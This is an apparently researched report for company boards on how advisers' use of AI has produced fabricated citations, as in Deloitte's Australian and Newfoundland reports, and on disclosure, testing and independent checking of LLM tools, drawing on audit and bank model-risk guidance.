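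In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review independently whether the Targeted Compliance Framework, the system that automates penalties for welfare recipients, was working as intended. Deloitte's final report, dated 4 July 2025, attributed two books to Lisa Burton Crawford that she confirmed she had never written, and cited one of them on five pages. It also cited an article by Carolyn Adams that does not appear to exist, and gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney. A journalist's query in papers released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) suggests that Deloitte used Carney's article to support a point about software design, although the article criticises the conditions placed on welfare.

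The Associated Press' *Deloitte to partially refund Australian govt for AI errors in report* (2025) adds that the report included an invented quotation attributed to a Federal Court judgment. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, told the AP he had alerted the media. The *Australian Financial Review* raised the errors with the department and Deloitte on 22 August, seven weeks after the report's date.

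The department knew Deloitte was using AI to analyse computer code. Deloitte had proposed this in writing, with a list of risks, and after an internal assessment the department agreed to a set of ChatGPT-based tools running on its own systems. The known errors came from other uses of AI. According to Deloitte's letter of 2 September 2025, which the Department of Finance (2025) released, the team also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's own AI platform, for two "publishing related tasks" at the end of the project. It used them to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. For the citations, the team gave the AI its source list, the draft citations and a style guide. Staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

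Deloitte said in the same letter that it had told its client about the "nature and cause of the errors". Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the employment department, disagreed, writing on 8 September that Deloitte had at no point told the department that generative AI was the cause. She also wrote that Deloitte had acknowledged its team did not follow the firm's internal policy on telling clients about AI use, so having a disclosure rule was not enough. The letters contain no explanation for this, but one possibility, based on the phrase "publishing related tasks", is that people disclose the AI use they think of as analysis and forget the use they think of as tidying up.

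Deloitte's accounts of its human oversight are also hard to reconcile. The letter of 2 September says that staff had reviewed the AI output in accordance with their training and the firm's policies. Six weeks later, Deloitte's Australian chief executive, Joanne Gorton, apologised in a letter and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). If the department had asked in July for confirmation that competent people had reviewed the work, it would probably have received it.

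Press reports put the contract at A$439,000 or A$440,000. A notice on AusTender, the government's procurement system, originally valued it at about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. In the letter, Rishniw asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11 including tax. The department at first declined to say how much Deloitte would repay, but a spokesperson later confirmed to CFO Dive that the firm had refunded more than A$97,000. Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025) gives the same figure from a Senate hearing the previous evening. Deloitte therefore repaid about 22% of the price.

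The corrected report, dated 26 September, followed a review directed by Deloitte's chief risk officer. According to Deloitte's covering letter, the methodology sections now disclosed the agreed use of AI in the technical work. The letter lists no similar disclosure for the tools that had damaged the citations. Readers of the new version thus learned about the AI use that had caused no known errors. The corrections were also incomplete. According to the department's web page for the report, Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), another version replaced this one on 3 February 2026 "to address identified corrections".

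Deloitte maintained throughout that the errors did not affect its findings, and the department kept the recommendations. But officials told senators in December that the finance department was reviewing Deloitte's place on the list of approved suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025).

### Deloitte's staffing plan for Newfoundland and Labrador

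The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador paid Deloitte about C$1.6m for a plan to guide ten years of hiring in its health service. The health department published the 526-page plan in May 2025. In November a local news outlet, The Independent, revealed that the plan cited research papers that do not exist (*Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I*). Canadian HR Reporter's *AI errors* counts at least four. According to Fortune (2025), the plan used invented papers in its cost-effectiveness analyses and credited real researchers with work they had not done. CTV News reports that one of the invented papers was titled "The cost-effectiveness of local recruitment and retention strategies for health workers in Canada".

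The province asked Deloitte to review the entire plan (The Independent, *Provincial government responds to Deloitte report found to contain false citations*). Deloitte acknowledged that the citations were wrong (Global News, *Deloitte report for Newfoundland government found to have apparently false citations*) but said that it "firmly stands behind the recommendations" (The Independent, *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*). Particle News, an aggregator and so a weaker source, reports that Deloitte denied that AI had written the plan but admitted, six months after publication, that it had used AI selectively to support a small number of citations.

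Deloitte's assurance that the findings still stand is easier to accept in Australia than in Newfoundland. The Australian review examined a computer system against policy and law, and its conclusions about the code could be right even if the books in its footnotes do not exist. The Newfoundland staffing plan cited a study of the costs and benefits of recruiting locally, which is much closer to the substance of the plan. If that study does not exist, correcting the footnote leaves the cost estimate that relied on it unsupported, and somebody has to find other evidence or withdraw the estimate.

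In 2026 the provincial government was still "reviewing options related to compensation", according to CFJC Today, and was trying to close loopholes in its rules on contractors' use of AI.

### Marketing reports from EY, KPMG and PwC

The other three firms published their reports themselves, mainly to show their expertise and attract clients. Nobody commissioned these reports to inform a decision, so they are weaker evidence about client work than the two Deloitte reports. They still matter to a board because analysts who research a market often use free reports from well-known firms.

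GPTZero, which found the errors in all three cases, has a commercial interest in them because it sells an AI detector and a citation checker. It ends its investigations by inviting readers to try the checker. Going Concern's *EY Gets Busted and Yeets Cybersecurity Report Littered With AI Hallucinations* says that the accounting news site learned of the EY case from a press release sent on GPTZero's behalf. Fortune (2026) notes that critics often fault AI detectors for false positives, in which the software attributes human writing to a machine. Edward Tian, GPTZero's chief executive, told the magazine that checking citations is different because the software looks for the cited work on the web and in academic databases. But the tool flags any citation it cannot verify online, which GPTZero concedes produces more false positives.

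EY Canada's report on loyalty fraud, in which GPTZero found invented citations, names two partners and a senior manager as its authors. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* shows that the report gives US$200bn as the value of all loyalty points in one place and as the value of unredeemed points alone in another. The report cites a Forbes article for the first claim and a McKinsey report for the second, but neither source exists. GPTZero traced the McKinsey citation, word for word, to a blog post published six months earlier on a financial technology site. According to Information Age, EY Canada withdrew the report and said it was looking into how it had come to publish it.

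KPMG International published *Total Experience*, a report about customer service and agentic AI, in October 2025. By GPTZero's count, only five of its 45 citations accurately identify a real source. Another 28 paraphrase a real source's title or get another detail wrong, and 12 are too vague to trace. For example, the report cites a 2019 press release from a Japanese railway company as evidence that the company uses AI agents, but the press release does not mention AI. Engadget's *A report on the benefits of AI was reportedly full of AI* says that the Financial Times verified the inaccuracies. The organisations named in the findings all disputed KPMG's claims about them, and KPMG removed the report from several websites, according to The Decoder.

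The figure of five in 45 measures only how accurately KPMG described its sources. GPTZero separately assessed whether the sources supported the text for the 33 citations it could match to a source. It judged that 12 sources supported the claim, seven supported it in part and 14 did not support it. The two assessments often differ for the same citation. Only one of the five accurate citations fully supports its claim, while six of the 16 that GPTZero classed as hallucinations lead to a source that does support the claim. An analyst who checks only that each source exists could therefore approve a false statement and reject a true one.

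GPTZero found only four invented citations in four reports that PwC Middle East published between 2024 and 2026, but unsupported claims in the text were a bigger problem. One report says that public bodies in Denmark, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Australia use a PwC framework called Citizen Pulse. None of the sources it cites supports this, and GPTZero found little public evidence that the framework exists, although PwC Australia seems to have run surveys under the same name. Another report says China has 13 million public charging points for electric cars, while the source it cites gives 3.58 million. International Accounting Bulletin says that the Financial Times verified GPTZero's research and that the reports were meant to help partners win consulting work. The Decoder reports that PwC Middle East told the newspaper it was "updating a limited number of supporting citations".

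GPTZero infers that AI caused the errors mainly from their pattern and from its own detector, and the EY and PwC statements quoted in the press do not settle whether it did. One of the PwC reports accidentally discloses AI use through a web address with a tag that ChatGPT adds to its links.

### A model statement for the supplier purchase

The statement below covers McCullough Robertson's five expectations in under 250 words. The facts are invented.

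> **How AI contributed to this paper.** The deal team used an LLM to search the supplier's 900 customer contracts for change-of-control clauses, research the market, draft the executive summary and format the references. The bank used AI to choose comparable companies for its valuation. The law firm says it used none. Two lawyers read the contracts of the ten largest customers in full, along with 50 drawn at random from the other 890. They found one clause that the LLM had missed, in the random 50. Nobody has read the remaining 840 contracts, which include 14 poor scans that the LLM may have misread. An analyst checked the market research against every source and removed two claims that the sources did not support. The LLM also proposed a growth rate of 9% a year. The supplier's sales have grown by 5% a year since 2021, and signed orders support 6% for next year only. The chief financial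 officer chose 6%. If growth is below 4%, the company would be paying too much. The chief financial officer recommends the purchase on this basis and is responsible for the accuracy of this statement.

The statement mentions the formatting of references because that is where Deloitte's Australian report went wrong. The analyst compared each source with the text, rather than only confirming that it exists, because many of the real sources behind KPMG's report do not support its claims. The statement includes the bank and the law firm because management is most likely to overlook AI use by outsiders.

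The most useful sentences in the statement are those management would have preferred to leave out. One missed clause in a random sample of 50 contracts suggests about 17 more among the 840 that nobody has read, though with such a small sample the true number could plausibly be anywhere from almost none to about 90. A director can then ask how much revenue the 840 contracts bring in, and whether the lawyers could read the 100 most valuable of them before the vote.

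A shorter version might read, "AI tools assisted in the preparation of this paper, and management has reviewed all content." That statement could be true of the same acquisition and still be of no use to a director.

### What a statement cannot do

Disclosing the use of AI does not correct errors in the analysis; somebody still has to look for them. If Deloitte's July report had said that AI completed the citations, it would still have cited two nonexistent books attributed to Crawford. Outsiders exposed all five cases and did not need a disclosure statement to do so. They used knowledge of the field, ordinary reporting or software that searches for sources.

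People may also stop reading the statements. Most large consultancies already use AI for research, so nearly every large board paper could soon carry one. The emails in which Deloitte sent its corrected report to the Australian department each end with a long paragraph about confidentiality and liability, and it is very unlikely that anyone there studied it. An AI statement that uses the same words every month will probably get as little attention.

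Other readers may react too strongly. *Deloitte AI report* (2025), a newspaper report on the corrected Australian review republished by RealKM, quotes a critic who said that readers could not trust the recommendations because "the core analysis was done by an AI". He had reason to be angry that Deloitte had not originally disclosed the method in its report. But the letters describe AI that supported the analysis of computer code, with the client's consent, and he could not tell from a bare disclosure which findings depended on it. Advisers who expect this reaction have a motive to disclose as little as possible. If a statement is more detailed, directors may instead check only the parts it attributes to AI and assume that everything else is sound.

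Even a complete and honest statement covers only the AI use that its author knows about. EY's false McKinsey citation was in circulation before EY published it, and GPTZero found that chatbots were repeating claims from the EY, KPMG and PwC reports. An analyst could copy one of those claims into the market research for the supplier and truthfully state that they had used no AI.

Supporters of the second view can accept most of this and still defend disclosure, because readers cannot verify a whole paper and a statement tells them where to check. If an official at the Australian department had known in July that an LLM completed the references, they could have looked up twenty of them in a library catalogue that afternoon, before the department published the report. Outsiders found the same errors after the client had published the work and paid for most of it, and in Newfoundland finding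 them took half a year.

This defence only works if the statement is specific. "AI assisted with this report" would have been true of the Australian review, but it would have directed the official to the code analysis, the one use of AI that the department had already assessed. Management can make a specific statement harder to ignore by putting each warning beside the figure it concerns. If the board paper says that few customers could leave, the next sentence should say that nobody has read 840 of the contracts. The warning is also more likely to survive there when a person or an LLM condenses the paper. The statement can omit routine uses such as spelling correction, and how much else it includes should depend on the size of the decision.

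Boards can also give advisers a reason to disclose. Rishniw based her demand for repayment on the problems with the final report and Deloitte's failure to follow its own policy on telling clients about AI. A company's contract with a consultancy could require disclosure of every use of AI, including summarising and formatting, and allow the company to hold back the last payment until it receives that disclosure.

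That would still leave the item on error rates in McCullough Robertson's list. In the model statement, management can report one missed clause in 50 because two lawyers read 50 contracts after the search. If nobody had done so, management could honestly say only that it does not know how often the LLM misses a clause.

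## Third view: test the AI tool before relying on it

Management can find out how often an LLM misses a clause by running it on contracts whose contents lawyers already know. Supporters of the third view want management to run this test before anyone relies on the tool, and to report the result to the directors.

Their case is strongest when nobody can explain how the model reached an answer. Nobody at the company can look inside the LLM to see why it left one particular contract off the list, and the vendor usually can't either. The best available evidence is then the model's measured performance on similar tasks. Doctors rely on many blood tests in a similar way. Few of them could explain the chemistry behind one patient's result, but they know how often the test misses the disease in people who have it, and they trust it to that extent.

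A measured error rate also doesn't depend on how confident the finance chief sounds, and it is easier to get for software than for people. An LLM can read 300 old contracts in an afternoon, but no law firm would have its trainees do that just to count their mistakes. Boards have therefore approved acquisitions for decades without knowing how often the people who searched the contracts missed something. An LLM with a known miss rate of 1% might well be a better choice than reviewers whose miss rate is unknown.

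### What the UK audit regulator tells audit firms

The Financial Reporting Council's guidance of 30 March 2026, which also lists the five output defects, gives detailed advice on testing. It covers tools that auditors use in their own work, so a director who applies it to management's tools is extending it further than the regulator did. That is reasonable where the task is the same, such as searching contracts. The case is weaker for the market research and the growth forecast, because an audit firm can measure a procedure against auditing standards, while management has no equivalent standard for a forecast.

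According to the FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), the guidance codifies good practice and does not respond to any known deficiencies in audits. The guidance explains how a firm could test an LLM, but it contains no error rates for any tool, so it is not evidence of how well LLMs do in such tests.

The guidance covers three risks to the quality of an audit. One is deficient output, which can occur because the LLM performs badly, the parts of the system work badly together, or somebody supplies poor instructions or information. For example, an auditor might upload a partly outdated memo about a client from last year, leading the tool to prioritise the wrong matters. Or an auditor might tell the tool to assess a set of controls one at a time and combine the results, without asking it to look for weaknesses that the controls share.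 The overall assessment may then be too favourable, even though the LLM followed the auditor's instructions.

People can also misuse sound output. For example, an auditor might treat a tool's risk assessment as a conclusion when the firm meant it to inform the auditor's own judgement.

The remaining risk is a non-compliant methodology, in which the firm's rules allow a procedure that falls short of auditing standards, even if the tool works and staff follow the rules. AI can make this more likely because a tool can examine every item instead of a sample, but its result for each item may be less conclusive than an auditor's test. The firm may be unable to quantify how the two approaches compare, so it has to use judgement.

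A company could make the same kind of mistake on the £200m purchase without noticing. Suppose its acquisitions manual counts an LLM search as a legal review of the contracts. Even if the search ran perfectly and the staff followed the manual, the board would still have no lawyer's opinion on what the clauses mean.

To reduce the risk of deficient output, the guidance describes four kinds of mitigation:

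- **Design and development.** The firm builds the system for its intended use, for instance by splitting a long task into steps or by sending calculations to a separate program.
- **Certification.** The firm tests the tool and approves it for that use.
- **Staff education and governance.** The firm teaches staff when and how to use the tool, and sets rules for them.
- **Human review and oversight.** Competent people check the output or, with an agentic system, approve steps along the way.

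A firm can balance testing, training and review, doing more of one and less of another. If a tool performs consistently well in tests and trained staff use it properly, a lighter review of its output may be enough. The firm's goal is what the guidance calls "appropriate confidence" in the output. There is no numerical threshold for this, and the right level depends on how the auditor will use the result.

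The guidance allows a firm to accept a higher risk of errors from an AI tool if the whole procedure still leaves less audit risk than the alternatives would. Directors can make the same comparison. An imperfect search of all 900 contracts is probably an improvement if the company would otherwise have read only the 60 largest, provided that somebody still reads those 60. It may not be an improvement if lawyers would otherwise have read all 900.

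### Certification for a stated use

A firm certifies a tool for a specific use. An LLM certified for finding change-of-control clauses needs a separate certification for market research, even though it appears under the same name on the company's list of approved software. The firm has to judge how broadly to define a use. A broad definition means fewer certifications, but each may take more work.

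The certifying team examines the tool's inputs, including its standard prompts and the sources it searches, and how its components fit together. Both inspections are limited with an LLM because developers may not share the training data or explain the model's internal logic. Testing the outputs therefore matters more than it might with other software.

The guidance recommends testing ordinary cases, edge cases, a diverse range of cases and known weaknesses. For the contract search, an ordinary case would be a contract with the clause under its usual heading. In an edge case, the clause might be in a schedule or never use the words "change of control". A diverse range could include poor scans, contracts in other languages and contracts that the parties later amended by letter. To test for overconfidence, a known weakness, the team could remove three pages from a contract and see whether the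 LLM reports the gap.

A tool can pass without a perfect score. The number of defects the firm tolerates depends on how serious they are, how it will use the output and how much people will check afterwards. A director told only that a tool is certified therefore knows very little about how reliable it is, and needs to ask what score it got and what further checking the certifiers assumed.

Under the guidance, a firm may also have to certify the tool again if an update materially changes its performance, the firm wants it for a materially different use, problems appear, the relevant standards or policies change, or enough time has passed. Before full certification, a firm can release a tool to a few teams, who often carry out the usual procedure in full alongside it. A company that has no time to certify a tool before a deal could do this on a smaller scale by having lawyers read one batch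 of contracts without seeing the LLM's list, then comparing their findings with the list.

### Why the auditor still has to read the minutes

Auditors often read a client's board minutes to work out where the accounts might be wrong. In one of the guidance's worked examples, a hypothetical firm builds an LLM tool that summarises the minutes and flags the passages most likely to matter. The firm worries that the LLM will omit, distort or invent information.

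Software first divides the minutes into segments and gives each a fixed identifier, so that every part of the summary can cite the passage it came from. The LLM then works in three stages, each with its own prompt. It summarises each meeting, looks for themes that emerge only across the whole period, and combines the results. The prompts require it to include any matter whose relevance is uncertain and to leave out anything that is not in the minutes. Specialists write these prompts, and an auditor who wants to change one has to consult a central team.

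The firm then tests the tool on minutes from organisations of different sizes and sectors, and refines the prompts when early tests reveal defects. It warns staff about those defects and about the LLM's tendency to sound confident when it is wrong. It certifies the tool without requiring perfect accuracy.

The firm still requires the auditor to read the minutes. Its designers considered a more complex system whose summaries might be good enough to use without that step, but they doubted that current models could reach that quality consistently. They also judged that having the auditor read the minutes was a more efficient way to get the same confidence. Because of this requirement, the firm tolerated more defects in certification than it would have if auditors relied on the summary alone.

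The firm's decision makes sense because minutes are fairly short and a reader cannot spot an omission from the summary alone. The tool cannot save much reading, but it helps the auditor concentrate on the right passages and may find a theme the auditor would have missed. A director who reads only ChatGPT's summary of a board pack is relying on an untested prompt, with no certification and no second reading.

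The guidance's other worked example relies much more on testing the tool. An LLM examines a client's revenue contracts for signs of risk, a separate component gives each contract a score, and the auditor tests the contracts that score above a threshold. Nobody checks each score, so the firm treats the tool's performance in testing as a good proxy for its performance in use.

The auditor can tolerate some misses under this arrangement, because they want reasonable assurance about the client's revenue, may get part of that assurance from other procedures, and stay alert for signs that the tool has sorted the contracts badly. A miss is more serious in the search of the supplier's contracts. If the LLM overlooks the largest customer's clause, later procedures may not catch it before the company pays.

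### How banks test their models

Banks use statistical models to estimate things such as how many borrowers will default, and their supervisors have long told them how to manage the risk that a model is wrong. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, issued the best-known American guidance, SR 11-7, in April 2011. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026. The new version, SR 26-2, keeps the main methods.

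A bank's risk committee can ask whether a model has been independently validated. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes validation as assessing, generally before anyone uses the model, whether it performs as expected and what its limits are. The people who challenge a model need the expertise to criticise it, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get it changed. The guidance treats the rigour of the review as more important than the reviewers' position in the bank's structure.

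The committee can also ask for outcomes analysis, which compares a model's output with what happened. This works well for loans, because a bank makes thousands of them and soon learns how many borrowers have defaulted. A company that buys one supplier gets only one outcome, years later, so its board could instead ask how earlier forecasts turned out when the same team produced them in the same way. Rerunning old forecasts with an LLM is less informative than it looks, because its training data may include the outcomes.

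Banks also keep a model inventory, a record of the models in use with enough information to understand their individual and combined risk. The combined risk matters because models that share data or assumptions can fail at the same time. If the company, its bank and its consultancy all ask the same LLM about the supplier's market, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate analysts.

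None of this applies directly to the LLM in the acquisition, even if the buyer is a large American bank. A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves each bank to choose suitable controls under its own risk management. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30bn in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. It also contains nothing about what a board should do.

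American supervisors still ask about generative AI. In June 2026, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* cited unnamed sources who said that the agencies were using existing frameworks, including model risk management, to assess banks' use of AI. On 4 November the OCC issued a framework for its own examiners that imposes no new requirements on banks. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC recognises that validating a system once may not be enough if its outputs vary or its behaviour changes with updates and prompts. The OCC still encourages banks to run tests that allow for hallucinations and for different answers to similar prompts, as the National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* reports.

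In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, sets out five principles for managing model risk in its statement *SS1/23* (2023). The statement took effect in May 2024 for banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. The principles cover identifying models and classifying their risk, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce the remaining risk. The PRA also expects audit committees to receive reports on how well their firms manage the risk of the models behind their financial reporting.

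SS1/23 is still in force, with changes. An April 2026 amendment requires these banks to assess their stress-testing models against it, as Lagan explains in *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23*.

Unlike the American agencies, the PRA did not exclude generative AI. Its principles apply to any model that informs business decisions, whatever the technology and whether or not a vendor supplied it, and they mention the risks of AI in techniques such as machine learning. It is still arguable whether an LLM that searches contracts is a "model" or just software. In October 2025 the PRA discussed with 21 firms how to apply SS1/23 to AI (PRA (2025)). *Letter from Sarah Breeden and Sam Woods to the Chancellor*, by two deputy governors of the Bank of England, reports that most participants in a separate set of AI roundtables saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI. Regulated firms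 seldom ask for more rules, so their view is weak evidence that the existing principles are enough.

*Model Risk* (2026), the consultancy iason's summary of an Alan Turing Institute report on adapting SR 11-7 and SS1/23, gives one reason to doubt this view. Generative AI brings new risks because it relies on large vendor-hosted models, produces qualitative outputs and sits in systems that keep changing. A validator can subtract a predicted default rate from the actual one, but has to decide what counts as an error in a page of market research.

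### What a perfect score on 300 contracts proves

The contract search is well suited to testing because each contract either contains a change-of-control clause or does not. Suppose the company runs the LLM on 300 old contracts before the search, all of which contain the clause, and the LLM finds it in every one.

The true miss rate could still be above zero. If the LLM misses a proportion *p* of such contracts, the chance that it finds all 300 is (1 − *p*)^300, which is about 5% when *p* is 1%. Any higher miss rate would make a perfect score even less likely, so statisticians would give about 1% as the 95% upper bound on the miss rate. After a perfect score, dividing three by the number of tests gives a quick estimate of this bound.

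Suppose 120 of the supplier's 900 contracts contain the clause. If the miss rate is 1%, the chance of finding all 120 is 0.99^120, or about 30%, so the chance of missing at least one is about 70%. The table repeats the calculation for other test sizes, again with no misses.

| Test contracts containing the clause | Upper bound on the miss rate | Chance of missing at least one of 120 at that rate |
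|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 97% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30% |
| 7,000 | 0.04% | 5% |

The 70% figure is cautious because it assumes the highest miss rate reasonably consistent with the test result. The true miss rate may be far lower. Someone who considered every miss rate from 0% to 100% equally likely before the test would put the chance of at least one miss at about 29% after the perfect score. Neither figure would justify telling the board that the list is complete. The company would need about 7,000 test contracts with known clauses to bring the cautious figure down to 5%, and few companies have that many.

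The test would, however, have revealed a high miss rate. If the LLM missed one clause in ten, the chance of a perfect score on 300 contracts would be practically zero. The board therefore has good reason to prefer this tool to an untested one and to expect only a handful of misses, perhaps none. If lawyers also read the largest customers' contracts in full, any missed clause would be in a smaller customer's contract.

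Directors should ask how many of the test contracts contained the clause. If management picked 300 contracts at random from a set like the supplier's, only about 40 would contain it, and even a perfect score on those 40 would be consistent with a miss rate of up to 7%. Directors should also ask about false alarms. An LLM that flags every contract will never miss a clause, but it leaves the lawyers with 900 contracts to read. Some false alarms are worth accepting, since a lawyer can dismiss one in minutes but won't review a contract that the LLM failed to flag.

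The calculation assumes that errors are independent, meaning that missing the clause in one contract doesn't make the LLM more likely to miss it in the next. In practice, errors often cluster. An LLM that misreads one law firm's standard wording may miss the clause in every contract that uses it. If the 300 test contracts came from only ten templates, and the LLM handles all contracts on the same template alike, the company has effectively run only ten tests, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 26%.

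The calculation also assumes that the test contracts are similar to the supplier's. The company's own files may be clean, recent and in English, while the supplier's include faxes from 1998. A check of the real contracts can expose the difference. In the model disclosure statement, lawyers checked 50 contracts at random and found one clause that the tool had missed. If 120 of the 900 contracts contain the clause, a random 50 would include only about seven of them. With a miss rate of 1%, the tool would miss a clause in those seven about 7% of the time, so the board should suspect that the test was too easy and give more weight to what the lawyers found.

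Finally, the test needs a correct answer key. If lawyers compiled the key by reading the old contracts once, they may have missed some clauses, probably the ones that an LLM tends to miss too.

### Prompts that nobody tested

Certification covers the prompts that the testers used, but staff can type whatever they like into most LLMs. One analyst might ask the LLM to "list every clause that lets the customer end the contract if the supplier's ownership changes", and another might ask whether "anything in here could hurt us after the deal". If the company tested the software with prompts like the first, the board would learn little from the test about the second search. The Financial Reporting Council accepts that certification cannot evaluate the prompts people write as they work.

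A small difference in the wording of an instruction can matter. The guidance gives the example of a tool that is asked to summarise a complex document, with no further detail. The LLM may shorten every part by a similar amount, although some parts are much more relevant than others.

Supporters of testing reply that companies can use a library of prompts that specialists have written and tested. The deal team would have to use the library's wording for the contract search, so the test results would apply to that search. But the company would give up some of an LLM's usefulness, because even a large library cannot cover the variety of questions people want to ask. An acquisition always raises questions that nobody expected, and an analyst who finds a strange penalty clause late in the evening will not wait for the central team to approve a prompt.

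A library therefore suits routine questions. For other questions, the guidance recommends reviewing the output more extensively, because central testing provides less confidence. The company can also try several versions of a question on contracts with known answers. The exact wording matters less if the results hardly change, but the guidance treats large changes as a reason to control prompts more strictly.

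Agentic systems are even harder to test, because the orchestrator may write instructions for the other components while it runs. The contract-scoring tool in the guidance avoids most of this problem because people designed its whole workflow, specialists wrote its prompts, and it refers a contract to a person when it is uncertain. A company can make an agentic system easier to test by limiting it in the same way, but it will lose some of the flexibility it bought the system for.

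### Models that change after the test

A test in March is weaker evidence about a search in September if the vendor has updated the LLM in between. The update may improve the LLM on average but still make it worse at finding one type of clause.

The guidance recommends version control, which means tracking updates and controlling whether and how they reach the company's tools. Where the vendor allows it, the deal team can stay on the tested version until the board has voted. The guidance also advises recertification when an update materially changes performance, but the company usually cannot know whether an update has done that without rerunning at least some of the tests. Rerunning them takes little work if the company has kept its 300 contracts and the correct answers. The company should add new contracts from time to time, because a team that keeps adjusting its prompts until the LLM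 passes the same 300 will get a score that overstates the tool's accuracy.

Version control is harder when the company doesn't know it has bought an LLM. Daniel Clark, who chairs the technology board of an accountants' professional body, complains in ICAEW's *How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026) that the FRC's guidance offers little on working with vendors. He points out that most of the AI tools auditors now use are features vendors have added to existing products. According to the National Law Review, the OCC's framework encourages banks to consider whether a vendor must give advance notice of material changes and whether the bank has enough rights to test the system. Other companies could ask for the same terms, although a small customer of a large software company may not get them.

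The same difficulty arises with advisers. The company cannot test the in-house LLM of the bank that valued the supplier, but it can ask the bank what tests it ran, on what kind of task, and whether the model has changed since. An independent assurance report on the tool would help, but the guidance notes that an audit firm may still run its own tests for its own use.

Ian Pay, who leads data analytics at the same professional body, adds that smaller audit firms lack the specialist teams that the guidance assumes. Most companies that buy a supplier lack them too. A finance team can still keep 30 old contracts with known clauses and test the tool on them on the morning of the search. A perfect score would be consistent with a miss rate of up to 9.5%, which is far too high to support a claim that the list is complete. But a tool badly damaged by an update would probably fail the test, and the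 team would find out before searching the supplier's 900 contracts.

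## Fourth view: have someone independent check the work

A finance team that wants the purchase to go ahead can test its LLM in good faith and still get an inflated score. The team picks the 30 old contracts, probably tidy ones that it remembers, and decides when the result is good enough to stop. It also drafts the statement on how AI was used and briefs the chief financial officer for the board's questions. Supporters of the fourth view argue that, even if everyone is honest, all this evidence comes from people who want the same decision, so the board should get some of it from someone with no stake in the answer.

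The independent person also has to check the analysis against its sources. An outsider who only reads the board paper and finds it sensible adds very little. A lawyer from another firm who chooses 100 contracts herself, reads them and compares them with the LLM's list produces new evidence from a sample that management did not choose. She would find a clause in those contracts that the list had omitted, whether an LLM, a trainee or a partner had missed it, and she would not need to understand the LLM.

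The consultants' reports support this argument. Deloitte's staff had reviewed the AI output in the Australian report, but a university researcher and a newspaper exposed the errors. Shareholders have also long refused to take a company's accounts on management's word. The auditors who check those accounts have the most developed rules for testing management's estimates.

### How auditors test an estimate

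Company accounts contain many figures that nobody can look up, such as the amount a bank will lose on its loans or the value of goodwill. Auditors call these accounting estimates. Many countries use or adapt the International Standards on Auditing, where ISA 500 covers evidence in general and ISA 540 covers estimates. Auditors of companies listed in the United States follow AS 1105 and AS 2501, issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the American audit regulator.

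Both sets of standards offer the same three approaches. An auditor can use any of them, alone or in combination, under PCAOB's *AS 2501*:

- Test the process the company used to arrive at the figure.
- Develop an independent expectation and compare it with the company's figure.
- Examine later events or transactions that bear on the figure.

Testing the process depends most on management, because the auditor starts from management's own spreadsheet and may not think of risks it leaves out. The PCAOB staff's *Audit Focus* warns that cognitive bias can lead auditors to anchor on management's estimate and give too much weight to evidence that confirms it. IFAC's summary of the international standard, *ISA 540 (Revised)*, says auditors must not design their tests in a way that favours supporting evidence or excludes contradictory evidence. Divilly's *ISA (Ireland) 540 (Revised December 2018)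 Auditing Accounting Estimates and Related Disclosures* explains that auditors also need more persuasive evidence as the risk of error rises.

Directors can apply the rule on bias without knowing how to audit. They can ask whoever checked the growth forecast what evidence would have shown it to be too high, and whether anyone looked for that evidence.

### Whether an AI tool counts as a specialist

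Companies often pay a valuer, an actuary or another specialist for the analysis behind an estimate. ISA 500 calls this specialist a management's expert. Where the expert's work matters enough, the standard requires the auditor to evaluate the expert's competence, capabilities and objectivity, find out what the expert did, and judge whether the work supports the figure in the accounts. The auditor would have an obvious reason to doubt the objectivity of a valuer whose fee depended on the deal closing. TSCPA's *PCAOB Issues New Requirements on Auditing Accounting Estimates, Specialists* describes similar American rules, which apply whether the company employs the specialist or hires one from outside.

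An LLM does not fit this category, because ISA 500 defines a management's expert as an individual or organisation, and the American standard refers to a person or firm. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the international standards, acknowledges in its *Catalog of Issues and Possible Actions* (November 2025 edition) that its standards state or imply that experts are human, and asks whether that assumption is still valid. The board gave the question low priority because it had received little feedback about it.

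A consultancy that uses an LLM is still an organisation, so it can be management's expert. But according to the same catalog, auditors may struggle to evaluate an expert's work if the expert used a tool whose results nobody can explain. Audit regulators already find that auditors do not consistently evaluate whether the conclusions of experts they hire themselves are relevant and reasonable.

ISA 500 reserves the term "external information source" for an outside individual or organisation whose information suits a broad range of users, such as a national statistics office. Management might prefer to put an LLM in this category, because auditors generally trust outside sources more. But if an LLM repeats the office's inflation forecast, the source is the office, and the auditor can look up the forecast. A growth rate that the LLM makes up in reply to one analyst's prompt does not fit the definition,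 because it was meant only for that analyst, whose wording helped to produce it.

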